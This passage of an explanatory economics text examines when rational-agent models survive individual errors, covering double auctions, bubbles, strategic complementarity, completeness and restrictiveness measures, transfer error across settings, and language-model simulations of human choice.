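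Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose 100 people estimate what a used car is worth, and their estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of $1,000. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of only $100. But if they all overlook the same $500 repair, the average will be about $500 too high however many people there are. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, point out that the errors psychologists have documented are mostly shared. Anyone who trusts the rational model of a market therefore needs a reason other than averaging to expect the market to correct these errors.

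### Smith's auctions

Vernon Smith's early experiments seemed to supply one. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), he divided students into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good. Each buyer had a card showing the most she could pay for one unit, each seller had one showing the least he could accept, and nobody saw anyone else's card. Anyone could call out a price at any time, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction. When trading stopped, everyone began another round with the same card.

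In the first test, 11 buyers had cards running from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the cards of 11 sellers covered the same range. At $2.00, six buyers can buy and six sellers can sell, so the theory predicts six trades at that price. The rules also allowed 11 trades at 11 different prices, with the $3.25 buyer buying from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on. But the average price was $1.80 in the first round and within three cents of $2.00 from the third round on, with five to seven trades a round. Prices moved towards the predicted level in eight of Smith's ten tests.

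In one of the two exceptions, every seller had the same minimum of $3.10, so the predicted price left them no profit, and the actual price settled about 20 cents higher. Smith later repeated this test, this time paying people their profits plus five cents a trade, and by the third round every trade was at $3.10. The other exception came from a small change to the trading rules, which let only sellers call out prices, as in a shop. Some buyers overpaid in the first round and then refused high offers, which kept prices below the predicted level.

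*Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade from 2,000 classroom experiments* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) confirmed on a much larger scale that prices and quantities in double auctions come close to the theory. The data came from MobLab, a classroom app in which two of the researchers own stakes. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Supply and Demand Model Predicts Behavior in Thousands of Experiments* (2020) notes that the students earned no money. The data also include the ultimatum game, where the simple theory again did very badly. Unpaid classroom players therefore fitted the rational, selfish model in one game but not the other, which suggests that the auction format accounted for much of the model's success there.

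### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested this by replacing human traders with computer programs that made random bids and offers. The programs' only restriction was that they could not buy for more than the good was worth to them or sell for less than it cost them. This was enough to bring the market close to 100 per cent efficiency, meaning that the traders together made nearly all the possible gains from trade.

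Smith's first test shows how this is possible. The six predicted trades are worth $7.50 in total, the sum of the six buyers' cards minus the sum of the six sellers' cards. If the $1.75 buyer trades in place of the $2.25 buyer, the total falls by only 50 cents, or 7 per cent. The total would fall further if the $3.25 buyer missed out, but she can accept almost any offer, so she seldom will. Random trading therefore tends to produce mistakes that reduce the total only slightly.

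Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the restriction on bids is not part of the auction. An auctioneer can't know that a buyer values a bicycle at $300, and can't stop her from bidding $400 if she has the money. Refusing to trade at a loss takes a little rationality on the trader's part, and the random programs did not trade efficiently without that restriction.

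This is right about most markets, but Smith's rules forbade trades at a loss, so in his laboratory the restriction did come from the institution. Gjerstad and Shachat's other objection is about prices. The random traders' prices had a typical standard deviation of 8.53 within a round, compared with 1.70 for people, and did not settle over successive rounds. The figure was 1.74 for a program that learned from earlier bids which offers were likely to succeed. Steady prices are therefore some evidence that traders learn, but efficient trading is hardly any evidence that they maximise.

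A model with random traders can sometimes predict better than the theory. A price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, but in laboratory markets it does, and Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, reproduced many of the effects with random bids. However, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication in which their original result depended crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. An economist who relies on an institution to make up for irrational traders therefore has to know its rules in detail.

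### The same auction with shares

In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams ran double auctions for an asset that traders could resell. It paid an uncertain dividend after each of 15 periods and was then worthless. If the average dividend were 10 cents, for example, the asset would be worth $1.50 at the start and 10 cents less after each payment. The experimenters kept everyone informed of this value, so rational traders should have had little reason to trade and no reason to pay much more than the asset was worth.

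Instead, prices typically rose far above the asset's value and collapsed near the end. According to Fehr and Tyran, they sometimes exceeded the most that the remaining dividends could pay. Professional stock traders produced bubbles as readily as students did. The bubbles disappeared when the same group went through the whole experiment three times, but few investors get to repeat the same situation like this.

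The auction was much the same as in 1962, so the institution alone cannot explain why the rational model works. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, accepts that some market outcomes depend on the traders' intelligence and others do not. Resale is the important difference here. In 1962 a buyer with a $2.50 card gained at most $2.50 from the good, whatever anyone else thought of it. A share is also worth what the next person will pay, so a trader who knows it is overpriced may still profit by buying it. Hoare's Bank did this during the South Sea bubble of 1720 and made more in two years than in the previous 20.

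### How one person's error affects the others

The economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman worked out in 1985 why this matters. Choices are strategic complements when people gain by moving in the same direction as others. For example, if the other cafés in a street raise their prices, a café owner can raise hers too. Choices are strategic substitutes when people gain by moving in the opposite direction. If other farmers plant more wheat, its price will fall, so a farmer should plant less.

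A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. Measure every choice from the one that people would make if everyone were rational. A share n of people choose e too high. The rest foresee the average and respond to it as well as they can, so if the average is too high by a, they move by b × a. The slope b is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. The average combines the two groups:

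a = n·e + (1 − n)·b·a.

Solving for a gives

a = n·e / (1 − (1 − n)·b).

Suppose half the people err by 10 (cents for the cafés, or tonnes for the farmers).

| Slope b | Error in the average | How the others move | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (complements) | 8.3 | 6.7 up | 3.3 |
| 0 | 5 | not at all | 10 |
| −0.8 (substitutes) | 3.6 | 2.9 down | 12.9 |

When b is 0, the rational people only dilute the error. Rational café owners make it worse, because they do better by following the mistaken ones, while rational farmers partly correct it. As b approaches 1, a few people's errors can shift everyone's choices. If b is 0.95 and only one person in ten errs, the average is off by 6.9. When b is strongly negative, the error in the average nearly vanishes. If b were −20, it would be less than 0.5 even if half the people erred.

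The last column suggests another effect, which Fehr and Tyran describe. The gap between the groups is also the distance between an erring person's choice and her own best choice. If her loss grows with the square of that gap, the same mistake causes a loss about 15 times as large when b is −0.8 as when it is 0.8. The mistaken farmer therefore has a much stronger reason than the mistaken café owner to notice and correct her error.

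### Testing the condition

Fehr and Tyran tested the idea with a game in which four players repeatedly set prices. Halfway through, they cut the game's money supply, so all prices ought to fall at once. They calculated that if three players expect the last average price to continue and the fourth is fully rational, prices should take 11 periods to adjust under complements but only two under substitutes. If nobody is rational, prices should take 12 periods in both cases. The formula above leaves out the faster adjustment under substitutes because it holds the error e fixed, whereas the three non-rational players update their expectations after every round.

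Fehr and Tyran (2008) report in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* that real players adjusted very slowly under complements and almost immediately under substitutes. About 70 per cent of the players facing substitutes went straight to the new equilibrium. They were therefore more rational than the calculation had assumed, as one would expect if people think harder when mistakes cost them more.

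An earlier version of the game, with complements, showed that prices can go wrong even when people are not confused. When the payoff tables were in money terms, prices stayed too high for a long time after the cut. When each person instead played against three computers she knew to be rational, prices fell quickly. Most players evidently understood the game but expected others to be misled by the larger numbers, and under complements players earn more by acting on that expectation. An economist who tested each player alone would have greatly underestimated n.

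Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, set the slope directly. Groups of six people forecast a price over and over and earned money for accuracy. The price depended on their own average forecast. Hommes gives the two rules, which apart from small random shocks were

price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) and

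price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60).

The plus sign represents a market for shares, where people who expect a high price buy and so push it up. The minus sign represents a market for crops, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and so bring it down. If everyone forecasts 60, they are exactly right in both markets. If everyone forecasts 70, the price in the share market is 69.5, so they have almost no reason to change their forecasts. In the crop market the price is 50.5, and they can all see that they were badly wrong.

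Prices in the crop markets quickly settled near 60, while those in the share markets tended to swing slowly around it. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the experiment, covers only 13 markets. But the two kinds of market differed only in the sign of the feedback, so the comparison is unusually clean. The participants' forecasts also moved closely together, so averaging could not remove their errors.

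If one person in such a group forecasts 10 too high, and the other five know this and respond perfectly, the formula gives an average forecast that is 8.1 too high in the share market and 0.9 too high in the crop market.

### What the rational traders can do

The slope also depends on whether rational people can act on what they know. Fehr and Tyran describe an experiment by Ananda Ganguly, John Kagel and Donald Moser, who turned a problem like the Nairobi screening question into a market. A share paid 500 if a company succeeded and 50 if it failed, and an analyst who was right 80 per cent of the time predicted the outcome. Most traders trusted the analyst and ignored how often companies succeed.

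When success was rare (15 per cent) and the analyst predicted it, these traders valued the share at 410, while its correct value was about 235. Rational traders saw this and wanted to sell, but each had started with only two shares and could not sell short (sell borrowed shares). Prices stayed close to the mistaken value. When success was common (85 per cent) and the analyst predicted failure, the mistaken value was 140 and the correct one about 314. The rational traders wanted to buy, and each had enough cash to buy every share in the market. Prices were much closer to the correct value, although most traders were still making the same error.

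Short selling reduced bubbles too. In a version of the 15-period experiment that allowed it, the average price came very close to the share's value. Outside the laboratory, a short seller can run out of money before the price falls, so allowing short selling does not guarantee a strongly negative b.

Someone also has to see the error. In another experiment that Fehr and Tyran describe, Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt based an asset on the Monty Hall problem. A player picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize, and the player may then switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles her chance of winning, but most people don't switch. Assets that included the right to switch traded at about the correct price if at least two of the six traders understood this, but only a quarter of the groups had that many.

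### Confidence

Rational traders have more influence when they trade more than the others. If 40 per cent of people answer a question correctly and everyone bets the same amount on their own answer, 40 per cent of the money will be on the correct answer. That share rises to 67 per cent if those who are right bet three times as much as those who are wrong, and falls to 18 per cent if those who are wrong bet three times as much as those who are right. The formula therefore depends on the share of the money behind an error, which may be very different from the share of people making it.

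Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, compared these possibilities in betting markets, auctions and committees, using 15 standard problems on which people tend to make mistakes. On some problems, people who were wrong were less confident and participated less, which greatly reduced the error in the group's result. On others, they were just as confident as people who were right, so the error persisted or grew. The link between confidence and accuracy explained much of the difference between problems. An experimenter can measure that link before a market opens by asking people for their answers and how sure they are of them.

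### How close this comes to a rule

The formula can be turned into a range of validity like the one for Galileo's law. If the user can tolerate an error of t in the average, and t is smaller than e, the rational model will do as long as

n < t(1 − b)/(e − t·b).

Suppose the people who err are each off by 10, and the user can accept an error of 1. The model is then accurate enough if fewer than 10 per cent of people err when b is 0. The limit rises to 17 per cent when b is −0.8 and falls to 2 per cent when b is 0.8. With the slope in the share market of Heemeijer and colleagues, it is 0.5 per cent. Complements are therefore a stronger reason to distrust the model than mild substitutes are to trust it.

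To use the inequality, an economist has to measure the size of the shared error, the share of money or influence behind it, and the slope. She can measure the first two by giving people the task individually and recording how much they would stake on their answers, though she must also ask what they expect of each other. The slope is harder to measure. She can often tell its sign from the structure of the market, such as whether buyers can resell, but she usually has to estimate its size from how people reacted in the past. The slope can also change. Someone who buys a share to keep may sell when the price rises, while someone who plans to resell it next week may buy more. Evans, Hommes and colleagues argue in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing* that prices respond more strongly to expectations when traders look less far ahead, and they report laboratory results consistent with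 this.

The formula also assumes only one equilibrium. Fehr and Tyran ran another price-setting game with a good equilibrium and a bad one. The bad one had larger money payoffs, but they bought less. Groups that saw the money payoffs drifted to the bad equilibrium. A few players tried to lead the others out by setting very low prices, but this was expensive and they gave up. In a case like this, a temporary error can have a permanent effect, which the inequality does not capture.

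Experimenters could find out how much these gaps matter by testing participants individually, setting b anywhere from −0.95 to 0.95 through the price rule, and recording the predicted error before the market opens. If markets with the same predicted error turned out very differently, the formula would be missing something important. If the predictions held, economists could test them on a real market when the rules on short selling are about to change, because they would know which way b should move before prices changed.

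## Does a model that fits in one setting carry over to another?

Economists estimate a slope, an error rate or a utility curve from data on one setting, but they usually want to predict something else, such as next year's market, behaviour in another country or the effect of a tax that nobody has tried. They could refit the model once data from the new setting arrive, but by then they no longer need the prediction. They therefore have to know in advance which new settings the model can predict without refitting.

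### How much of the predictable part a model predicts

Suppose a researcher describes two gambles, a 50 per cent chance of $20 and a 10 per cent chance of $20, and asks people how much guaranteed money would be just as good as each. Half the people value the first gamble at $6 and half at $8. For the second, half say $2 and half say $4. A model that uses only the prizes and probabilities cannot predict every answer, because people value the same gamble differently. At best it can predict the average answers, $7 and $3, which differ from each person's answer by a dollar.

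Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure that allows for this. She and three colleagues proposed it in 2022 and called it completeness, the share of the achievable reduction in prediction error that a model attains:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error).

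A naive rule predicts that people value each gamble at its average payout, here $10 and $2. Its average squared error is 6. Predicting people's average answer for each gamble gives an error of 1, so a model can reduce the error by at most 5. Expected utility theory, with utility assumed to be a power of the sum of money, fits best when that power is about 0.74. It then predicts $7.79 and $0.87. Its error is 3.58, so its completeness is (6 − 3.58)/(6 − 1), or 48 per cent.

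The theory does badly because these people value the first gamble at less than its average payout and the second at more, while a curve that implies caution about one gamble implies caution about both.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. Like rank-dependent utility, it replaces probabilities with decision weights. In a common version, the weight on a probability p of winning is w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ), and researchers choose δ and γ to fit people's answers.

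With δ = 0.54 and γ = 0.51, a 50 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.35 and a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.15. If value is proportional to the amount of money, the theory then predicts $7 for the 50 per cent chance and $3 for the 10 per cent chance.

| Prediction | First gamble | Second gamble | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payout | $10 | $2 | 6 | 0% |
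| Expected utility | $7.79 | $0.87 | 3.58 | 48% |
| Prospect theory | $7 | $3 | 1 | 100% |

Researchers have found something similar in real data. Liang reports that prospect theory is nearly complete for people's valuations of gambles with two outcomes. Economic models are also nearly complete for valuations of gambles with three outcomes, some simple choices under risk, and the average rate of cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They are far from complete for gambles with unknown probabilities, how people play an unfamiliar game, and how often people choose one gamble over another.

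To calculate completeness, a researcher needs the lowest achievable error. In a laboratory, she can ask many people about each gamble and average their answers. Outside the laboratory, she seldom has many answers to the same question, so she uses the error of a flexible machine learning program instead. If the program has too little data, its error will be too high and the economic model will look more complete than it is.

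A researcher can also use a high score to decide how to improve a model. If a model of gambles is already complete, no other formula using the same prizes and probabilities will predict better. She has to measure something new, such as people's age or how she described the gamble.

### A model that could have fitted anything

Prospect theory's perfect score in the table should count for less because the theory had two adjustable numbers and only two averages to match. If people had valued the gambles at $12 and $5 on average, the theory would have fitted just as well, with δ = 1.5 and γ = 0.68.

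Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Liang measure this freedom by fitting a model to behaviour that a computer has made up at random. Their measure is

restrictiveness = average error of the model's best fit to random behaviour / average error of a naive rule on the same behaviour.

A model that can fit anything scores 0, and one that fits random behaviour no better than the naive rule scores 1. Prospect theory scores 0.28 on gambles with two outcomes, so its near-complete fit to real answers about them is weak evidence that people weigh probabilities as the theory describes. Liang notes that the theory becomes more restrictive as gambles get more outcomes, so a good fit to complicated gambles would be stronger evidence.

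An earlier measure, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, is the share of possible data that a model can fit perfectly. It cannot distinguish a sensible restriction from an arbitrary one. For example, a chart could show one person's value for a poor gamble along the bottom and her value for a better gamble up the side. One model allows every point where she values the better gamble more, which is half of the chart. Another allows only the black squares of a chessboard drawn over the chart, which also cover half of it. Both models get the same score on Selten's measure, but the second model is much less restrictive by the newer measure because it can come close to any point on the chart.

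The newer score depends on what the researcher counts as random behaviour. If she includes imaginary people who value a gamble at more than its top prize, almost any theory will look restrictive. A high score also doesn't by itself make a theory good, since the claim that everybody values every gamble at nothing is very restrictive and plainly wrong. A useful model scores well on both measures. The claim that people maximise something can fit any behaviour, so its restrictiveness is close to zero.

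### From one group of people to another

Neither measure shows what happens when a researcher fits a model in one place and uses it in another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, define transfer error as the error of a model that a researcher has fitted in setting A and tested in setting B. Some settings are harder to predict than others, so they also define a normalised version:

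normalised transfer error = error in B of the model fitted in A / lowest error in B of any candidate model fitted in B.

A score of 1 means that using a model from another setting adds no error, and a score of 2 means that it doubles the error.

They collected valuations of two-outcome gambles from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. They compared economic models with general-purpose machine learning programs, including a random forest, which sorts the data with many series of yes-or-no questions and averages the results. When they fitted and tested each method on different people from the same group, the machine learning programs usually did slightly better. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times as large as the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times as large.

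The methods ranked differently when each was fitted on one group and tested on another. With 44 groups, there are 44 × 43, or 1,892, such pairings.

| Method | Error within a group, compared with the random forest | Normalised transfer error, 5th percentile | Normalised transfer error, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 | 6.42 |

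Andrews and colleagues prove that these ranges also work as forecasts. If a researcher picks one group at random, fits prospect theory to it and applies the result to a new group from the same population of groups, there is at least an 81 per cent chance that the normalised transfer error will lie between 1.02 and 2.62. Wu (2026) proves a tighter guarantee for ranges of this kind in *Computational Methods in Economics*, a dissertation that includes the latest version of the paper. The chance is then at least 86 per cent, or 0.9 × 43/45, where 0.9 is the share of the 1,892 results inside the range and 43/45 allows for having only 44 groups.

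The two methods have the same lower limit, so the random forest sometimes transfers as well as prospect theory does, but it can also produce very large errors in new settings. A researcher who uses prospect theory avoids those errors but loses a little accuracy in the setting where she fitted the model. Prospect theory's advantage shrinks if she can fit both methods on three groups instead of one.

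### Familiar and unfamiliar gambles

The random forest might have transferred badly because it learned local habits. In some North American neighbourhoods with many Chinese residents, for example, houses sell for about 2.5 per cent more if their number ends in 8. A flexible program could learn this pattern from local prices and then apply it in a town where buyers have no preference for 8.

For one of the 14 papers, Olivier l'Haridon and Ferdinand Vieider asked people in 30 countries about the same gambles, so their data can be used to check this explanation. People valued 28 gambles in 29 of the samples and 24 of those gambles in the last. If local habits were the problem, the random forest should have done badly here too. Instead, its raw transfer error had almost the same range as prospect theory's.

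Wu adds a test that pools the people from all the countries and treats each of the 24 shared gambles as a separate setting, so a method has to learn from answers about one gamble and predict answers about another. Here the economic models beat the machine learning programs by an even wider margin than in the original test.

An example adapted from the paper shows why. Suppose people in one town value a 50 per cent chance of $10 at $3. A random forest trained only on this valuation will predict $3 for every gamble. Expected utility theory can fit it with a curve in which utility is the amount of money raised to the power 0.576. In a second town, people value the same gamble at $4, so both methods are off by a dollar. In a third, the gamble pays $20 with a probability of 10 per cent and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The utility curve predicts $10.87, but the random forest still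 predicts $3, even though the gamble always pays at least $10.

An insurer who offers an existing plan in a new country may learn as much from a table of past sales as from a model of rational buyers. If she designs a new plan, the table has no data on it, but the model can at least relate the new plan to the old ones.

She could also have foreseen some of the difference between the methods. Andrews and colleagues used only facts about the gambles to predict the ratio of the random forest's transfer error to prospect theory's. The most useful single fact was whether the prizes varied in the data used for fitting. The best guess for the ratio was 5.47 for the three of the 44 groups where they did not vary, and 1.43 for the others. Guessing the same ratio for every pair gave a squared error of 2.57. Using this single fact reduced the error to 1.75, and a program that used all the facts reduced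 it to 0.76. With that program as the best achievable, the completeness formula gives the single fact a score of (2.57 − 1.75)/(2.57 − 0.76), or 45 per cent.

A researcher can answer that question before making any prediction, so answering it is a small step towards establishing a range of validity. The answer helps her choose between two methods, but she can't tell from it whether the better one will be accurate enough.

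### New settings that differ from the old ones

The forecast ranges assume that the new setting is no more unusual than those already in the data. Researchers often have reason to doubt this. The American company Opower sent households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. In 2015 the economist Hunt Allcott found that the results from the first ten places to try the letters greatly overstated the savings in the next 101. Places where a programme is likely to work well may also be the most eager to try it first.

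Wu shows how far such differences weaken the guarantee. Suppose that no kind of data is more than Γ times as common in the population that the new setting comes from as in the population that the old ones came from, or less than 1/Γ times as common. If the researcher widens her range to allow for the worst case, the chance that it contains the new error is at least

0.9 × 43/(44 + Γ²).

This is 86 per cent when Γ is 1, 81 per cent when it is 2 and 56 per cent when it is 5. The formula has the form we want, because it relates a measure of how unusual the new case is to how far to trust the old results. But Γ is harder to calculate than gt/v_t, which one can work out for a falling body from its weight and width, because calculating Γ requires knowing a good deal about the new setting, including how people there behave. The comparison between the methods is more secure, since prospect theory's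 worst-case upper limit was no higher than the random forest's at any value of Γ.

### When the policy itself changes behaviour

A model is hardest to carry over to a setting that its user is about to create. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Each equation summarised how people had behaved, including how they had responded to earlier policies. He argued that a new policy would change what it was sensible for people to do, so the equations would no longer describe their behaviour.

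His best-known example was unemployment and inflation. Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment because each firm mistakes a general rise in prices for higher demand for its own product, and hires more people. For 20 years inflation moves unpredictably around 2 per cent, so people always expect 2. An economist studying the record finds that unemployment was 6 per cent in years with 2 per cent inflation and 4 per cent in years with 6 per cent inflation. She advises the government to hold inflation at 6. Once people expect 6 per cent, the last term is zero and unemployment returns to 6 per cent. Her equation fitted 20 years of data, and it would have passed any test on a year that she had set aside.

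Lucas wanted economists to start from people's goals and the limits on what they can do, which a policy is less likely to alter, and work out how people would behave under the new rules. That is a reason to expect the idealised agent model to be the part of an analysis that carries over. Daniel McFadden had some success with this approach in the 1970s, before the BART railway opened around San Francisco. He estimated from commuters' existing choices how much they cared about cost and travelling time, and predicted that 6.3 per cent would use the new trains. The official forecast was 15 per cent, and the actual figure was 6.2. McFadden said the accuracy was partly luck. Liang also mentions a study of cash payments to poor families on conditions such as sending their children to school, in which models of the families' decisions were a better guide to new places than machine learning was.

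But goals may not stay fixed either. If a worker judges her salary against the one she expected, a change in the tax rules may shift that reference point, and her weights for gains and losses would then lead to different choices. The claim that people "come to expect" 6 per cent inflation also assumes that they learn, which can be slow. Fehr and Tyran's players took many rounds to adjust their prices even after an announced cut in the money supply. A model of perfectly rational people may therefore be wrong about unemployment over the next three years even if it is right about the final level.

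The method of Andrews and colleagues does not normally cover this case, because the years before and after a policy are not two random draws from the same population. It could if the researcher had data on many earlier policies, though few governments have changed the same kind of rule often enough to provide it. For example, a tax office with records of 40 past reforms could fit its model to the years before each one, test it on the years after, and use the 40 errors to forecast the model's error on the next reform.

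### Searching for failures on purpose

Researchers can also look for a model's failures before they cause harm. A mechanic who looks under the bonnet of Hausman's used car knows which parts tend to break. The weak parts of a theory of choice are harder to see, so some economists have used computers to search for them.

In 2019, Fudenberg and Liang tested whether the level-1 model of how people play an unfamiliar game carries over to new games. A level-1 player assumes that her opponent is equally likely to make each available move, and picks her best response to that. The model predicted play in earlier experiments very well, but the experimenters had chosen those games for their own purposes, and the games may have shared features that suited the model. Fudenberg and Liang trained a program to predict from a game's payoffs how accurate the level-1 model would be. They then had a computer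 generate many new games, picked those on which the program predicted the model would fail, and paid people to play them. The model did predict play in these games badly. People's choices were not random, though, and another model explained them better.

People tended to avoid risk in the games where a machine learning program had predicted play correctly and the level-1 model had not. For example, suppose one move pays $90 against one of the opponent's three moves and nothing against the other two. Another move pays $25, $25 and $30 against the same three. A level-1 player chooses the first move, because it pays $30 on average and the second pays $26.67. If she values money by its square root, the first move is worth 3.16 on average and the second 5.16, so she chooses the second. With this one change, the level-1 model predicted as well as the machine learning program, and it continued to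 do well on games from other experiments.

Liang describes a similar repair to a model of how people learn when they play the same game repeatedly. The model was only about 30 per cent complete. Researchers used a machine learning program to discover that players sorted their possible moves into two classes and avoided repeating themselves within a class, much as tennis players change the direction of their serves too often. Once the researchers added this habit to the model, it matched the best program.

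In 2024 Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan turned the search into a contest. One side proposes a small set of choices, and the other tries to explain them with the theory. The first side looks for changes to a gamble that barely affect the theory's prediction but greatly affect what people do. Applied to expected utility theory, the procedure rediscovered the Allais choices without being given them. It also found the common ratio effect, which Kahneman and Tversky had reported in 1979. In their survey, 80 per cent of people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Dividing both probabilities in the first pair by four gives the second, so the theory requires the same preference in each. The procedure also produced violations that nobody had documented, and people in a new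 experiment made them.

These methods rely less on guesswork than Allais did, but they need something that already predicts people's behaviour better than the theory does, and they search only among the kinds of gamble or game that the researcher has described to the computer. They also look for the cases where the theory does worst, without showing how often people face such cases. Someone choosing a pension, for example, may never face anything like the gambles on which expected utility theory fails.

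### Mapping the possible experiments

To find out how common failures are, a researcher needs a fair sample of cases. In 2022 Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues argued that social scientists seldom have one. Each team runs an experiment with its own group size, stakes and instructions, and when two teams get different results, nobody can tell which difference in design was responsible. They proposed that researchers first list the ways in which experiments on a question can differ, then run experiments on a wide spread of the possible combinations. A theory should then predict the results for combinations that haven't been tested.

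Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues tried this in 2025 with public goods games. Suppose four players each have 20 coins and can put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each coin a player contributes earns the group two coins but returns only half a coin to her, so selfish, rational players will contribute nothing. In many versions, a player can also pay to reduce somebody else's earnings. Selfish, rational players won't do that either if they know when the game will end, so the model predicts that the chance to punish will make no difference.

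Real players do punish, and experimenters had disagreed for more than 20 years about whether punishment leaves groups better off. It can raise contributions and still lose the group money. For example, players might pay one coin to destroy three of another player's coins. If a group gains 10 coins from larger contributions but spends four on punishment, the punishment destroys another 12, and the group ends up six coins worse off.

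Alsobay and his colleagues varied 14 features of the game, including its length, whether players could talk to each other and whether they could see each other's earnings. Even two settings for each feature would give 16,384 combinations, so they sampled 360 conditions, with about 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from an increase of 43 per cent to a fall of 44 per cent. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of whether earnings would rise or fall, and most of the features changed each other's effects. The long disagreement therefore arose partly because studies had used different versions of the game.

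A statistical model fitted to these results then predicted the outcomes of new experiments better than either experts or members of the public. Researchers can use it in advance, because all 14 features are known before anyone plays. However, it covers only online games for small sums between strangers. A researcher who wants to know how fishermen will treat a neighbour who overfishes has to decide for herself how the 14 features apply to their village.

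### Which changes matter?

Expert judgement might supply what a model leaves out. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested whether researchers can foresee which changes to an experiment will alter its results. Their experiment gave people a dull task, pressing two keys in turn, and compared many ways of motivating them, such as different rates of pay. They repeated the experiment exactly, compared people of different ages, sexes and countries, and changed the task and how they measured the work. Beforehand, they asked experts to predict how similar the results would be each time.

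The exact repetition gave almost the same results, and the results were also similar for people of different ages and sexes. The experts had expected much more variation. Changing the task and the measure of output made more difference, mostly because the new task gave noisier results. The experts misjudged which changes would affect the results, just as the economists in Enke and colleagues' study overestimated the effect of large bonuses.

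Both findings count against relying on unaided judgement about how well a result will carry over to another setting. They do not show that judgement is useless, because the experts in these studies were forecasting unfamiliar changes without feedback on their earlier forecasts. Binmore would not expect anyone to do well under those conditions.

### Models fitted to millions of choices

Another way to deal with unfamiliar cases is to collect so much data that few cases remain unfamiliar. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with Centaur, which they built by further training Meta's language model Llama on written records of 160 psychological experiments. The records covered more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised psychological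 models did. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or gave participants three options where the training data had two.

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts well for the right reasons. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction always to give a particular answer. A person would have followed it, but Centaur often still predicted the answers that people had given under the original instructions. This suggests that it was relying on patterns in the sequence of choices rather than on the instructions. Such a model may fail when a task has new instructions but familiar-looking data.

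Centaur's input also includes the earlier choices of the person whose next choice it predicts. Someone who has picked the left-hand option nine times will probably pick it again, and a model can learn this without learning much about how people decide. A government planning a new tax has no earlier responses to that tax to predict from.

Ori Plonsky and colleagues (2025) kept more of the theory. They started with BEAST, a psychological model of risky choice in which people compare average payoffs but are also swayed by a few outcomes they happen to imagine. They gave the model's ideas and predictions to a machine learning program, which learned when to depart from them. The combined model won a competition to predict choices between gambles. It also predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on large datasets, and carried over well to experiments outside its training data. This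 agrees with Andrews and colleagues' finding about prospect theory, since in both cases some theory of the chooser helped with unfamiliar gambles. But Plonsky and colleagues tested the combined model only on gambles that an experimenter had described to volunteers.

A model trained on a large dataset can also learn errors specific to the setting where the data were collected. In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues examined a neural network trained on an online dataset of about 13,000 choice problems. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, online participants chose it less reliably than people in a laboratory had, probably because they were paying less attention. The network learned these errors along with the participants' preferences, and more data of the same kind would not have corrected this.

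In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tried to avoid such problems by deciding in advance which settings their predictions should cover. They began with a game in which two players each ask for between $11 and $20 and receive that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other also gets a bonus. A player who expects her opponent to ask for $20 should ask for $19, but if he reasons the same way, he will ask for $19 and she should ask for $18. Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o, a language model, instructions that described different depths of this reasoning, and chose the mix of instructions that best matched fewer than 200 human choices. They compared this mix with instructions that had no basis in relevant theory, such as to behave like a historical figure or a Myers–Briggs personality type. These sometimes matched human choices equally well in one version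 of the game, but failed in others.

The researchers then listed 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the simulated players gave people's actual moves 1.54 times as much probability as the language model did without special instructions, 1.38 times as much as equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as an established model of limited reasoning did.

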